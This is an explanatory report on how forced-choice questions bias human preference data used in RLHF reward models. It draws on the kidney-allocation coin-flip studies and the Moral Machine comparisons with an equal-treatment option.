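# Measurement bias in forced-choice preference elicitation for human feedback data

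## How human choices become training data, and what forced choice assumes

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to learn what they prefer. Pollsters, economists, market researchers and companies that train AI systems all do this, often by showing a person two options and asking which is better. The question is a forced choice if the person must answer "A" or "B" and cannot say "equal" or "undecided". Someone who sees no difference between the options still has to pick one, and the dataset then records that person as preferring it.

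How much this matters depends on whether such answers cancel out across many people or push the results in one direction, and on how much of the error survives in a system trained on the data. In this report, the instrument is everything used to ask for an answer: the question, response options, scale, order and instructions. A rater is anyone who answers it, from a survey volunteer to a paid contractor.

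### From a comparison to a trained model

In AI, the best-known use of such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that human raters would probably prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the idea up to modern neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robots. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and said which showed the better behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 of these answers, which were gathered in under an hour. The method was attractive because people can recognise a good backflip even if they can't write a formula for one.

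In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote example answers, which the model learned to imitate. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking implies a winner for every pair in it, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. Each comparison becomes a label containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The label doesn't show how much better the chosen answer was, or how sure the rater felt.

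The labels go into a reward model, which gives each possible answer a score. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians published in 1952:

P(A chosen) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If r_A is higher by 1, it predicts that raters choose A 73% of the time, and if r_A is higher by 2, 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other.

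Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible under the model. Each label carries a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for one favouring B. A label for A pushes the gap between the scores up, and a label for B pushes it down. If many raters judged the same pair, the gap would settle where the predicted split between A and B matched the observed one. In practice, most pairs get few answers or none, so the model has to generalise from similar pairs.

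The formula also has an interpretation, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out. Each answer has an underlying value to the rater, some random noise gets added to it at the moment of judging, and the rater picks whichever answer then looks higher. On this account an exact tie practically never happens. A 50–50 split gives a gap of zero whether every rater is indifferent or half of them love A and the other half love B. (Extended versions of the formula do give ties a probability of their own.)

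In the last step, the language model trains against the reward model. It produces answers, receives scores, and shifts towards answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues give, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(β × score), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose that 55% of raters pick A over B, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.2, and that the language model originally produced the two equally often. With β at 10, an illustrative value, it now produces A about seven times as often as B. An instrument that shifts the split among raters by a few percentage points can therefore cause a much larger shift in the finished model's answers.

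It is hard to know from outside how far this describes the newest models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the balance between human and AI-generated preference data in the latest models is unknown. Where developers do use human comparisons, they still commonly reduce them to a chosen and a rejected answer.

### What the question takes for granted

RLHF assumes that the rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining many raters' answers recovers the true signal where they disagree (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). Forced choice also assumes that the preference is strict, meaning that the rater doesn't value the two options equally.

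Forced choice assumes more than economists usually do. The textbook assumption is completeness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines as a person either preferring A to B, preferring B to A, or being indifferent between them. Forced choice also rules out indifference. Even completeness is doubtful as a description of people. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* that it fails when people decide on uncertain information and have not made up their minds.

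RLHF began without forced choice. Christiano and colleagues let raters mark two clips as equally good or say that they were unable to compare them. An "equally good" response counted as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two scores together during fitting. "Unable to compare" responses were left out of the data. Under forced choice, both responses would have become ordinary labels, which push the scores apart.

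A finer scale doesn't necessarily help. Lambert describes an early Anthropic interface with an eight-point scale running from strongly favouring one answer to strongly favouring the other. The scale had no midpoint, so raters still had to favour one answer, and the training used only which answer they favoured.

The assumptions behind forced choice cause no problems for many tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these assumptions hold reasonably well when raters agree on what they are judging, have stable views about it, and answer through an interface that doesn't distort those views. For example, few raters will want a tie option when one answer to a sum is right and the other is wrong. The assumptions are doubtful when the two answers are close in quality or the question is about values.

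Designers like forced choice because it is quick, needs no shared scale and yields a usable label every time. The first two advantages belong to comparison in general. In Christiano and colleagues' study, raters took three to five seconds per answer on average, and they could always answer "equal" or "can't compare". Raters making comparisons also don't need to agree on what a 7 out of 10 means, and Ou and colleagues cite earlier work on how ratings drift when people read a scale differently. Only the guaranteed label comes from forcing a choice. A team that pays for every answer has reason to want it, since each "unable to compare" is a judgement it pays for and then discards.

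### Four ways to have no strict preference

People have different reasons for not wanting to pick A or B, and how an instrument should handle these cases depends on the reason.

Indifference is judging two options equally good. A classic example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a row of coffee cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker has no reason to favour either. This is a problem for any model built on scores, because if every neighbouring pair gets equal scores, the first and last cups must have equal scores too, even though the last has 999 grains of sugar and tastes quite different.

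Indecision is declining to choose, for whatever reason. Someone with one spare concert ticket and two friends who want it may toss a coin rather than pick, even while leaning towards one of them. Indifference is only one possible cause of indecision. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, collect several others from psychology and philosophy. Both options may be too poor to endorse, or so attractive that giving one up hurts. Each may be better in some respects and worse in others. In moral cases, people may also want somebody else to take responsibility.

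Incomparability is the case where neither option is better and they aren't equally good either. The standard example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. What separates this from indifference is a test that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains under the name of the small improvement argument. Make the legal career slightly better, say with a modest pay rise. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the rise would settle the matter. For many people it settles nothing. With two equally good cups of coffee, by contrast, a free biscuit beside one of them is enough. (The encyclopedia calls the lawyer's case "incommensurable" and keeps "incomparable" for a narrower one.)

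Philosophers disagree about whether incomparability exists. Some think one career is better but the chooser doesn't know enough to see which. Others think "better" is vague, like "bald", so no fact settles borderline cases. This disagreement mostly doesn't matter for instrument design, because on each of these views the person has no strict preference they could honestly report.

Having no opinion is a separate case. A voter who recognizes neither name on the ballot for a local water board may tick one to avoid leaving a blank. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. More information or an hour's thought might give the voter a real preference, but some comparisons can't be settled by any amount of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between losing the pyramids of Giza and losing the giant panda.

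Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue against the common view in economics that a person's choices must reveal complete preferences. They show that an observer may be able to tell indifference from indecisiveness by watching what someone chooses, but this takes a pattern of choices. A single choice of "A" looks the same whether the person strongly prefers A, is indifferent, is torn between the options or knows nothing about either.

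### Noise, measurement bias and sampling bias

None of this would do much harm if the errors in forced answers were random. Researchers usually treat each answer as a true value plus an error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to data labelling for machine learning, and gives the example of a person who watches three hours of television a day but reports two hours on one occasion and four on another. Such random noise makes each answer less reliable, but with enough answers the average comes out near three.

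Now suppose that everyone shaves an hour off out of embarrassment. The average settles at two, and a million more answers only make the two look more certain. Error of this kind, which comes from the instrument, pushes results in one direction and doesn't average out with more data, is measurement bias. (Embarrassment counts as the instrument's error in so far as a differently worded or more private question would have avoided it.)

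Chew and colleagues split labelling error into three parts, which come from the item, the person, and the occasion (for example, tiredness). Errors from the occasion tend to average out over repeated answers. Personal tendencies average out only if different people lean in different directions, and errors that an item causes in everyone don't average out.

Forced choice distorts the results when raters without a strict preference lean the same way. Suppose that of 100 raters, 40 prefer answer A, 10 prefer answer B and 50 are indifferent. If the indifferent raters pick at random, A gets about 65 votes and the reward model learns a gap of about 0.6 in A's favour. Allowing ties and counting each as half a vote would give the same result. But if B is longer, and nine in ten of the indifferent raters pick it because length looks like effort, A gets 45 votes and B gets 55. The reward model then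 ranks B higher, although four times as many raters prefer A.

Random picking can also distort the score. Without the 50 indifferent raters, A wins 80% of the votes and the gap is about 1.4, more than twice the 0.6 found when they are included. The 0.6 figure is better if the score should predict the share of all raters who would name A when pressed, and 1.4 is better if it should reflect only the people who have a view.

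Sampling bias, which comes from asking the wrong people, is a separate fault. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, distinguish stakeholders, meaning everyone an AI system will affect, from the smaller group that developers can afford to ask. Ouyang and colleagues used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model with a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers.

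Sampling bias and measurement bias are separate faults, and correcting one does not correct the other. If every stakeholder on earth answered the question, there would be no sampling bias, but the measurement bias would remain because everyone would have answered the same flawed question. Conversely, a perfect instrument used on 40 unrepresentative people would accurately measure the preferences of only those 40 people.

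### Two ways for a group to lose

Groups can lose by a biased instrument in two quite separate ways, and discussions of fairness in human feedback easily run them together.

Forced choice can disadvantage the people whom the choices are about. In the survey by McElfresh and colleagues, participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, knowing each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependants. Patients like these are the affected group, because the eventual decision favours or disfavours them whether or not anyone asked for their views. If many participants think an older and a younger patient have an equal claim, but tend to name the younger when they have to choose, older patients lose out. Recruiting more older raters wouldn't necessarily help, since they may also favour younger patients.

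Forced choice can also harm a group by misrecording its members' views when they act as raters. Suppose most raters in one town think all patients have an equal claim to a kidney, while most raters in another have firm views about who should come first. Forced choice records the second town's views accurately but turns the first town's view into preferences its raters don't hold. The first town's residents lose their say, even if none of them will ever need a kidney. The instrument lacks measurement invariance, meaning that it doesn't measure the same thing in the same way in every group.

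The two harms don't always fall on the same people. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) gives a small example in which they don't overlap at all. A community of three votes on whether to plant trees or build a playground. Anna prefers the trees. Basel and Cora are indifferent, but the ballot makes them name one option, and both happen to name the playground, as they would one time in four if they picked at random. The playground wins by two votes to one, although nobody prefers it. The ballot misrecorded Basel's and Cora's preferences, but the result harms only Anna, whose preference the ballot recorded correctly.

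## The kidney study: forced choice against the option to flip a coin

Anna, Basel and Cora are invented, so their vote shows only how forced choice could affect answers. McElfresh and colleagues measured how it affects real ones. They asked two groups of people the same questions about kidney patients and let only one group answer "flip a coin". Their first study, a small pilot, shows how much leaving out that option changes the results. In their second, they tried to work out why people want it.

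Each question involved one kidney and two patients, described by their age, number of dependent children and drinks per day before diagnosis. According to the instructions, the transplant would almost certainly succeed, and the patient who did not get the kidney would probably die within a year.

### Fifteen pairs of patients

In Study 1, two groups of raters answered the same 15 questions. The 62 raters in one group could choose to flip a coin, an option shown between the two patients on the screen, and the 60 in the other group could not. The appendix gives the group sizes as 60 and 59, but the rows in the paper's table of votes add up to 62 and 60 for every question except question 1. There, the table prints 2 coin flips, but 26 are needed to match both the 62 raters and the reported total.

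*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) reuses these questions to test language models and lists 14 of the 15 pairs. In nine of them, the two patients differ in only one respect. For example, one pair is an 18-year-old and a 32-year-old, neither of whom drinks or has children. The other five pairs involve more than one difference, as with a 90-year-old who didn't drink and a 32-year-old who had two drinks a day.

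The two patients differed in every one of the 14 pairs, yet raters still chose to flip a coin in 275 of their 930 answers (30%). Philosophers who defend tossing a coin usually have identical claims in mind, as in *Sophie's Choice*, where a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will die. Any reason she has for saving one child applies equally to the other.

The totals below use "majority patient" for whichever patient in a pair got more votes.

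| Votes | Majority patient | Other patient | Majority patient's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced group | 751 | 149 | 83% |
| Coin group, discarding the flips | 581 | 74 | 89% |
| Coin group, counting each flip as half a vote for each patient | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% |

Both groups favored the same patient on all 15 questions, so forcing a choice changed the margins but never the winner. McElfresh and colleagues use a hypothetical vote to show that it could also change the winner. X beats Y by 10 to 6 when everyone has to choose, but when people can abstain, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 people are undecided.

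### What the coin-flippers would have done

An analyst who has only forced answers has to guess how undecided raters chose. They might have divided between the patients in the same proportions as everyone else, in which case discarding the coin group's flips should give the same vote shares as forced choice. Or they might have picked at random, in which case counting each flip as half a vote for each patient should give the same shares. McElfresh and colleagues tested both guesses against the data and rejected them (p < 0.01 for each).

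The forced group's 83% lies between the two predictions. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 195 of the 275 flips (71%) would have been votes for the majority patient under forced choice. So the undecided raters leaned the same way as the others, but less strongly, and their forced answers don't cancel out.

The p-values look stronger than they should because the test treats every answer as independent, although each rater gave 15 of them. The most striking result is on question 10, which avoids this problem when taken alone because each rater answered it once. The forced group split 54 to 6. In the coin group, 22 raters chose the patient the forced group favored, 5 chose the other one and 35 flipped a coin. No other question had a majority for the coin.

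If each coin flip counts as half a vote for each patient, the majority patient gets 64% of the vote on question 10, compared with 90% in the forced group. With about 60 raters in each group, a gap that wide is very unlikely to be chance, even allowing for question 10 being the most extreme of 15. The groups would match only if about 34 of the 35 raters who flipped a coin had chosen the majority patient instead.

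The difference would affect a system trained on these answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap on question 10 is 2.2 with the forced votes and 0.6 with the half-votes. A system that copied a randomly chosen rater's answer would give the kidney to the less popular patient 10% of the time with the forced data and 36% with the coin group's data.

McElfresh and colleagues conclude from the pilot that people can be undecided even when two options aren't nearly equal. The test doesn't establish this, because a rater who thinks two patients have practically the same claim may still use a small difference as a tie-breaker when forced to choose, and many raters may use the same one. The pilot rules out random picking, but it can't show why people wanted to flip a coin.

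### Five reasons to flip a coin

To study the reasons, McElfresh and colleagues wrote five models of indecision. In each, the rater attaches a value u to each patient, and each of the three possible responses gets a score S. Random noise then enters the scores, and the rater gives the response that comes out highest. The probability of a response r is

P(r) = exp(S_r) / (exp(S_i) + exp(S_j) + exp(S_coin))

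where i and j are the two patients. This extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two responses to three. A threshold, λ, controls how readily the rater flips.

| Model | The rater flips when | Score for choosing i | Score for the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | the patients are close in value | u(i) − u(j) | λ |
| Max-δ | the patients are far apart in value | u(i) − u(j) | 2 × gap − λ |
| Min-U | neither patient has a strong enough claim | u(i) | λ |
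| Max-U | both patients have a strong claim | u(i) | 2 × min(u(i), u(j)) − λ |
| Dom | neither patient is better on every attribute | the smallest of the differences u_n(i) − u_n(j) | λ |

The gap is the size of the difference between u(i) and u(j), and u_n is the value from a single attribute, such as age. Swapping i and j gives the score for choosing j.

Min-δ is the usual assumption in preference modelling. Max-δ is the opposite assumption, which McElfresh and colleagues include for completeness, though they admit it seems counter-intuitive. Min-U and Max-U draw on research into how consumers choose between products.

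The models can give very different probabilities of a coin flip for the same two patients. Suppose a rater values one patient at 3 and the other at 2.5, with λ at 1. The probability of a coin flip is then 55% under Min-δ, 31% under Max-δ, 8% under Min-U and 63% under Max-U. Adding ten points to both values would change nothing under Min-δ and Max-δ, which, like Bradley–Terry, depend only on the gap between the patients. It would change the probabilities a great deal under Min-U and Max-U because those models also depend on how strong each patient's claim is.

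Dom covers conflict between attributes. Suppose one patient gains 2 points for being younger, the other gains 1 point for having more children, and both drink the same amount. The younger patient is ahead overall but worse on one attribute, so choosing that patient scores −1. Choosing the other scores −2. With λ at 1, the rater flips a coin 84% of the time.

(The printed formula for Max-U is stricter than the idea behind it. Leaving noise aside, the coin wins only if the weaker patient's value exceeds λ by at least the gap between the two patients. The proof in the appendix uses different scores, under which the coin wins whenever both values exceed λ.)

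### Taking the coin away

McElfresh and colleagues also needed an account of what an undecided rater does without a coin option. They assume two stages. The rater first draws one of the three responses, as if the coin were still there. If the draw is a patient, that is the answer. If it is the coin, then with probability q the rater draws again from the two patients only, keeping their relative odds, and with probability 1 − q picks one of them at random. This gives

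P(i when forced) = q × p_i / (p_i + p_j) + (1 − q) × (p_i + p_coin / 2)

where each p is the probability of that response when the coin is available. (The formula in the paper has q and 1 − q the other way round. This version follows the paper's description in words.)

Setting q to 1 is the same as discarding the flips, and setting it to 0 the same as splitting them. Study 1 rejected both values. On the pooled totals, a q of about 0.54 reproduces the forced group's 83%.

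Question 10 fits less well. Even if every undecided rater drew again, the majority patient would get only 81% of the votes, but the forced group gave that patient 90%. The 81% is based on only 27 votes, so the gap may be due to chance. If it isn't, the undecided raters favoured the majority patient more strongly than the decided raters did. This contradicts the two-stage account, but it could easily happen if people who don't think a difference matters still use it to break a tie.

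### Which reasons fitted the raters

After McElfresh and colleagues removed people who failed attention checks, Study 2 had 132 raters with the option to flip a coin and 132 without it. Each rater judged 40 randomly generated pairs of patients, who were aged 25 to 70, with up to two dependants and one to five drinks. Each sequence of pairs went to one rater in each group. In the coin group, 26 raters never flipped, which left 106 for the comparison of indecision models.

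The researchers fitted each model to 20 of a rater's answers and tested it on the other 20. A patient's value was a weighted sum of age, drinks and dependants. For comparison, they added a standard logit model with no special treatment of indecision, a model that answers at random, and a small neural network. The table shows the number of raters for whom each model predicted best.

| Model | Coin group | Forced group |
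|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | 29 | 26 |
| Max-δ | 11 | 31 |
| Min-U | 8 | 1 |
| Max-U | 22 | 1 |
| Dom | 0 | 2 |
| Standard logit | 5 | 4 |
| Random | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 |

No single reason for indecision fit every rater. In the coin group, Min-δ was the best fit for 29 raters, more than any of the other four models, but Max-δ, Min-U and Max-U together were the best fit for 41. This is stronger evidence than the pilot provided that people flip coins for reasons other than the options being nearly equal.

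The differences in accuracy are small, though. For the median rater in the coin group, Max-U gave the actual answer a typical probability of about 44%, against 43% for Min-δ, 41% for the standard logit and 33% for guessing. With only 20 test answers per rater, some of the rankings must be due to chance. The neural network nearly memorised the answers it trained on, scoring 96%, but did slightly worse than guessing on the rest for the median rater, even though it was the best model for 30 people.

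The forced group's answers are much less informative about the reasons for indecision. Min-δ and Max-δ are based on opposite explanations of indecision, yet they fitted the forced answers equally well. Both fitted those answers better than the standard logit did, and McElfresh and colleagues see this as a reason to model indecision even when raters can't express it.

Min-δ and Max-δ may have fitted better just because they could represent stronger preferences. If an undecided rater simply draws again, both models set the odds of choosing i over j at exp(2(u(i) − u(j))). Under Min-U, Max-U and the standard logit, the odds are exp(u(i) − u(j)). Doubling the weights in the second formula gives the first, but the researchers searched only for weights between −1 and 1. This limit would also explain why Max-U, which did well in the coin group, did no better than the standard logit in the forced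 group.

Raters generally favoured younger patients, lighter drinkers and patients with more dependants, and the weights on these attributes were similar whether or not raters could flip a coin. Forced choice made raters act on these existing preferences in cases where many would otherwise have declined to.

McElfresh and colleagues also fitted single models to many raters at once, for systems that have to serve a whole population. With 100 raters, the neural network predicted best in both groups. With only 20, it did badly and the simple models did better. So a developer with plenty of data could predict the answers without learning why people flipped a coin.

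Dickerson and colleagues later used the Study 2 answers to fine-tune four open-weight language models. They trained on 30 answers from each rater and tested on the remaining 10. The best model predicted 77% of the forced answers but only 66% of the answers from raters who could flip a coin. None of the four models had flipped a coin before fine-tuning. Afterwards they did, but they missed over 75% of the raters' flips, and more than 60% of their own flips were in cases where the rater had picked a patient.

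Larger models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, also rarely chose the coin flip when Dickerson and colleagues offered it, and rarely chose alternatives such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information." A developer who replaces human raters with models like these could add a tie option and still get almost only strict preferences.

### One drink apart

In their ethics statement, McElfresh and colleagues argue that forced choice can be unfair to the patients themselves. Their argument runs as follows:

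1. Patients A and B are identical, except that A has three drinks a week and B has four.
2. Raters who have to choose overwhelmingly give the kidney to A.
3. Most raters who can flip a coin do so.
4. Answers from raters who had the coin are closer to what people really want.
5. So forced choice is biased against B, and against others who drink more than average.

They state the conclusion cautiously, as an argument that "can be made". The fourth premise comes from earlier in the statement, where they call surveys without such an option inadequate for learning what people really value. Their reason is that adding the option changes the answers, but that change alone doesn't show which answers are truer.

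The second and third premises are claims about data. McElfresh and colleagues write that they observed this pattern consistently throughout their studies, but they give no figures for it. None of the 14 listed pairs from Study 1 compares a patient who had three drinks with one who had four, since the numbers there run only from zero to two. Two pairs, all of them 32-year-olds, differ by a single drink. The patients in one pair have no dependants and had zero drinks and one drink, while those in the other have two dependants each and had one drink and two.

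Only question 10 had a majority for the coin, so the third premise can be true of at most one of these pairs. The table of votes doesn't describe the patients in each question, and Dickerson and colleagues' list omits the original question numbers. McElfresh's doctoral thesis, *Practical Algorithms for Resource Allocation and Decision Making* (2021), reprints the table and links to a public repository of the individual responses, which, according to the paper, include the patients' details. Matching those details to the table would show whether question 10 was one of the pairs that differed by a single drink.

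Study 2 can't add much. Its patients were generated at random, so only about a dozen of its 5,280 pairs should have patients who differ by one drink and in nothing else. About three of those pairs would compare three drinks with four, each judged by one rater per group.

The ethics statement refers to drinks per week, but the survey screen showed drinks per day. Three or four drinks a day is heavy drinking, and raters may feel differently about an extra drink at that level than at three or four a week.

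Question 10 shows that respondents can be nearly unanimous under forced choice even when a majority would flip a coin if given the option. But the published figures don't establish that this happens whenever two patients are one drink apart, let alone that it affects everyone who drinks more than average.

### Is the coin the truer answer?

The case for the fourth premise starts from the wording of the question, which asked raters who *should* receive the kidney. Someone who answers "flip a coin" may mean that both patients should have an equal chance, because one drink is no reason to let a person die. McElfresh and colleagues offer this interpretation themselves, and if it is right, the forced vote for A misrecords the rater's view.

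They also offer a less flattering explanation, that people flip coins to avoid a difficult decision and perhaps responsibility for it. A rater might be fairly sure that A should get the kidney but not want to be the one who condemns B. If so, the coin option hides a preference that forced choice would have revealed, and introduces an error of its own.

Avoiding responsibility can't fully explain the coin flips. The number of flips ranged from 7 out of 62 on question 6 to 35 on question 10, so the details of the patients clearly mattered. A rater who only wanted to avoid responsibility would have wanted the coin just as much on every question, because the patient who missed out would probably die in each one. But the two motives can also work together, if people are most reluctant to take responsibility when they have only a weak reason for their choice.

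McElfresh and colleagues' models suggest that both answers may be accurate. In all five, a rater who flips a coin can still value A slightly more than B. In that case, the forced answer shows which patient the rater ranks higher, and the coin flip shows what the rater thinks should happen. A researcher studying attitudes to drinking might reasonably want the ranking, but the designers of a kidney allocation system need to know what raters think should happen, because the system would otherwise treat a tiny preference as enough reason to give A the kidney every time.

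The argument against forced choice requires that raters wouldn't want one drink to decide who gets the kidney, but they don't have to be indifferent between A and B. The "flip a coin" option doesn't distinguish these raters from people who are merely uncomfortable deciding. Separate options for "they have an equal claim" and "I don't want to decide" would help.

The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney* describes an earlier algorithm. Researchers asked nearly 300 Mechanical Turk workers to choose between hypothetical patients and used the answers to set the algorithm's priorities. The algorithm favours young, occasional drinkers with no history of cancer, so heavier drinkers could wait longer for a kidney because of the raters' views on drinking.

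People who believe in equal chances can also disappear from forced-choice data altogether. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) ran a kidney survey without a coin option, and in one of its studies they excluded raters who chose a patient with one year to live over an otherwise identical patient with twenty. They acknowledged that this might remove people who were deliberately allocating at random. Such a person, tossing a private coin, would fail the check half the time. (Study 2 of the coin experiment used a safer check, in which one of the two patients was already dead.)

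### What people say when they explain their choices

Votes alone can't settle what people mean when they choose to flip a coin, but interviews can bring out reasons that a survey misses. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public, who compared kidney patients and explained how they decided. The interviews took place between January and July 2024, and three of the researchers had also worked on the coin experiment.

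Six of the 20 people expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgements, and some said that more information about a patient might change their decision. None of the five indecision models covers this. A survey with a coin option might record such a person as flipping a coin when they actually want more information about the patient.

Four participants changed their opinions during the conversation, which is a problem for any method that assumes people arrive with settled preferences. Forcing an answer early in the interview would have recorded a strict preference that the person gave up within the hour. Repeated kidney questions have raised the same problem.

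The interviews also cast doubt on the weighted sums that Study 2 used to value patients. Ten participants applied thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some people ignored certain attributes to simplify the task, and some gave each patient points for favourable attributes. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the linear models common in this field don't capture how people reason about these choices, and that each person may need their own model.

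A rater might use a threshold, counting drinking against a patient only above five drinks a day. If patient A has three drinks a day and patient B has four, she has no preference between them, so a coin flip is her honest answer. If she has to choose, she may pick A because drinking is the only difference between them. That choice misrepresents her view, and a linear model would learn from it a penalty for every drink, including the first, and apply that penalty to patients she never saw.

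Twenty interviews can show that such reasons exist, but not how common they are. Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, while 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

### Whose answers these are

McElfresh and colleagues recruited all their raters through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and accepted only people in the United States who had completed more than 500 tasks with an approval rate of at least 98%. In Study 1, 68% of the raters were men, 82% were white and the average age was 35. In Study 2, only 3% of the coin group and 2% of the forced group were 60 or over, although a patient's age was one of three things they had to judge. Older raters might have used the coin more or less often.

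The patients were hypothetical, so flipping a coin had no consequences for anyone. A transplant committee would have to defend a coin toss to the family of the patient who lost, which might make the option less attractive. Having to defend a choice instead might make it more attractive. Real allocation also involves medical compatibility and logistics, which the survey left out. McElfresh and colleagues say their results should not guide transplant policy, which they leave to medical experts and policymakers.

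## The Moral Machine: forced choice against the option to treat people equally

McElfresh and colleagues questioned a few hundred people about kidney allocation, while the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars, collected answers from more than 2.3 million people, who had to choose every time. Even a sample that large can't remove measurement bias. Two psychologists later tested for that bias by giving one randomly chosen group of raters the extra option of saying that cars should treat people equally. Nearly everyone in that group chose this option when the question was whether to save women or men.

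### Thirteen crashes

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the site and its results. The site opened in June 2016 and gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that include a girl, an elderly man, a homeless person, a male executive and a dog. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer.

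Visitors saw the dilemmas in sessions of 13. One was completely random, and the other 12 were divided equally among six contrasts: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, young or old, women or men, fit or large, and high or low social status. The site also randomised three other dimensions, for a total of nine: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

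In the dilemmas about sex, every character had a counterpart of the opposite sex on the other side, such as a male doctor for a female doctor or a boy for a girl. A visitor who thought sex irrelevant could still decide by the traffic light or by whether the car would have to swerve, but had no way to say that sex shouldn't count.

### From clicks to weights

To find out how much each dimension mattered, Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a standard method for options that differ in several ways at once. It relies on the randomisation. Young groups and old groups stood in the car's path equally often, for example, so any difference in how often they survived must come from something other than where they stood. The weight for age is

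P(spared, if the younger group) − P(spared, if the older group)

averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. It came out at 0.49. Exactly one group survives each dilemma, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and the younger group must have survived about 75% of the time. The weight for staying on course was only 0.06, which corresponds to 53%.

The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare women over men, fit people over large people, executives over homeless people, and pedestrians who crossed legally over those who didn't. More balanced recruitment wouldn't have reversed the preferences against older people, men and people of low status. Among the nearly 493,000 visitors who filled in a survey about themselves, Awad and colleagues found that both men and women favoured saving women, though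 women did so more strongly.

"The Moral Machine experiment" compares these results with the rules that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, which prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age. The paper doesn't say that governments have to follow public opinion, but it warns of a strong backlash if a car that gives children no special status ever kills some, so it matters a good deal whether the 0.49 is right.

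A weight doesn't show how many people hold a preference. The age weight would be about 0.5 if every visitor saved the younger group three times in four. It would also be about 0.5 if half of the visitors always saved the younger group and the other half ignored age, perhaps by never letting the car swerve, so that their choices split evenly between young and old. Each session has only two dilemmas built around age, too few to reliably tell these kinds of visitor apart.

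The weights also depend on which dilemmas the site presented. At first, men always faced women and older people always faced younger ones. Awad and colleagues later added a few dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men, but left them out of the main results. They expected that counting these dilemmas equally would halve the weights for sex, age, fitness, status and species, while raising those for swerving, legality and being a passenger. They argued that this would make the comparison between the nine dimensions unfair. The 0.49 therefore describes only choices between younger and older people.

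### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the Moral Machine had found a preference for unequal treatment because it gave people no option to treat everyone equally. They replaced the crash scenes with eight policy questions, each on one dimension. For age, they asked whether self-driving cars should kill children and save elderly people, or kill elderly people and save children.

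In Study 1, raters from the United States and the United Kingdom answered these questions in one of two randomly assigned groups. The 1,129 people in the forced group could choose only between the two answers. The 1,223 in the other group could also say that cars should treat the lives of both kinds of people equally.

In the forced group, 87.7% chose to save women over men. In the group that could also choose to treat them equally, 97.9% did so, which leaves at most 2.1% who wanted cars to favour women. If the two groups were otherwise alike, between 87% and 90% of the people who wanted equality would have chosen women when forced. The coin-flippers in the kidney pilot also leaned towards the majority patient, but only about 71% of the time.

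Under the Bradley–Terry model, the forced answers give women a score about 2.0 higher than men's. If each answer in favor of equal treatment counts as half a vote for each sex, the gap is at most 0.04 in either direction.

Equality was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. It was less popular for age than for sex, at 77.3%. Bigman and Gray conclude that people want cars to ignore personal features such as age, sex and status, but may accept decisions based on features of the situation, such as how many people are in danger.

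The researchers excluded 647 people who failed attention checks, one of which asked whether an equality option had been available. That check may have been harder for one group than the other, which could have made the groups less alike. But the exclusions can't explain the result for sex. Even if all 647 people had been in the group with the third answer and none of them would have chosen equality, 64% of that group would still have chosen it.

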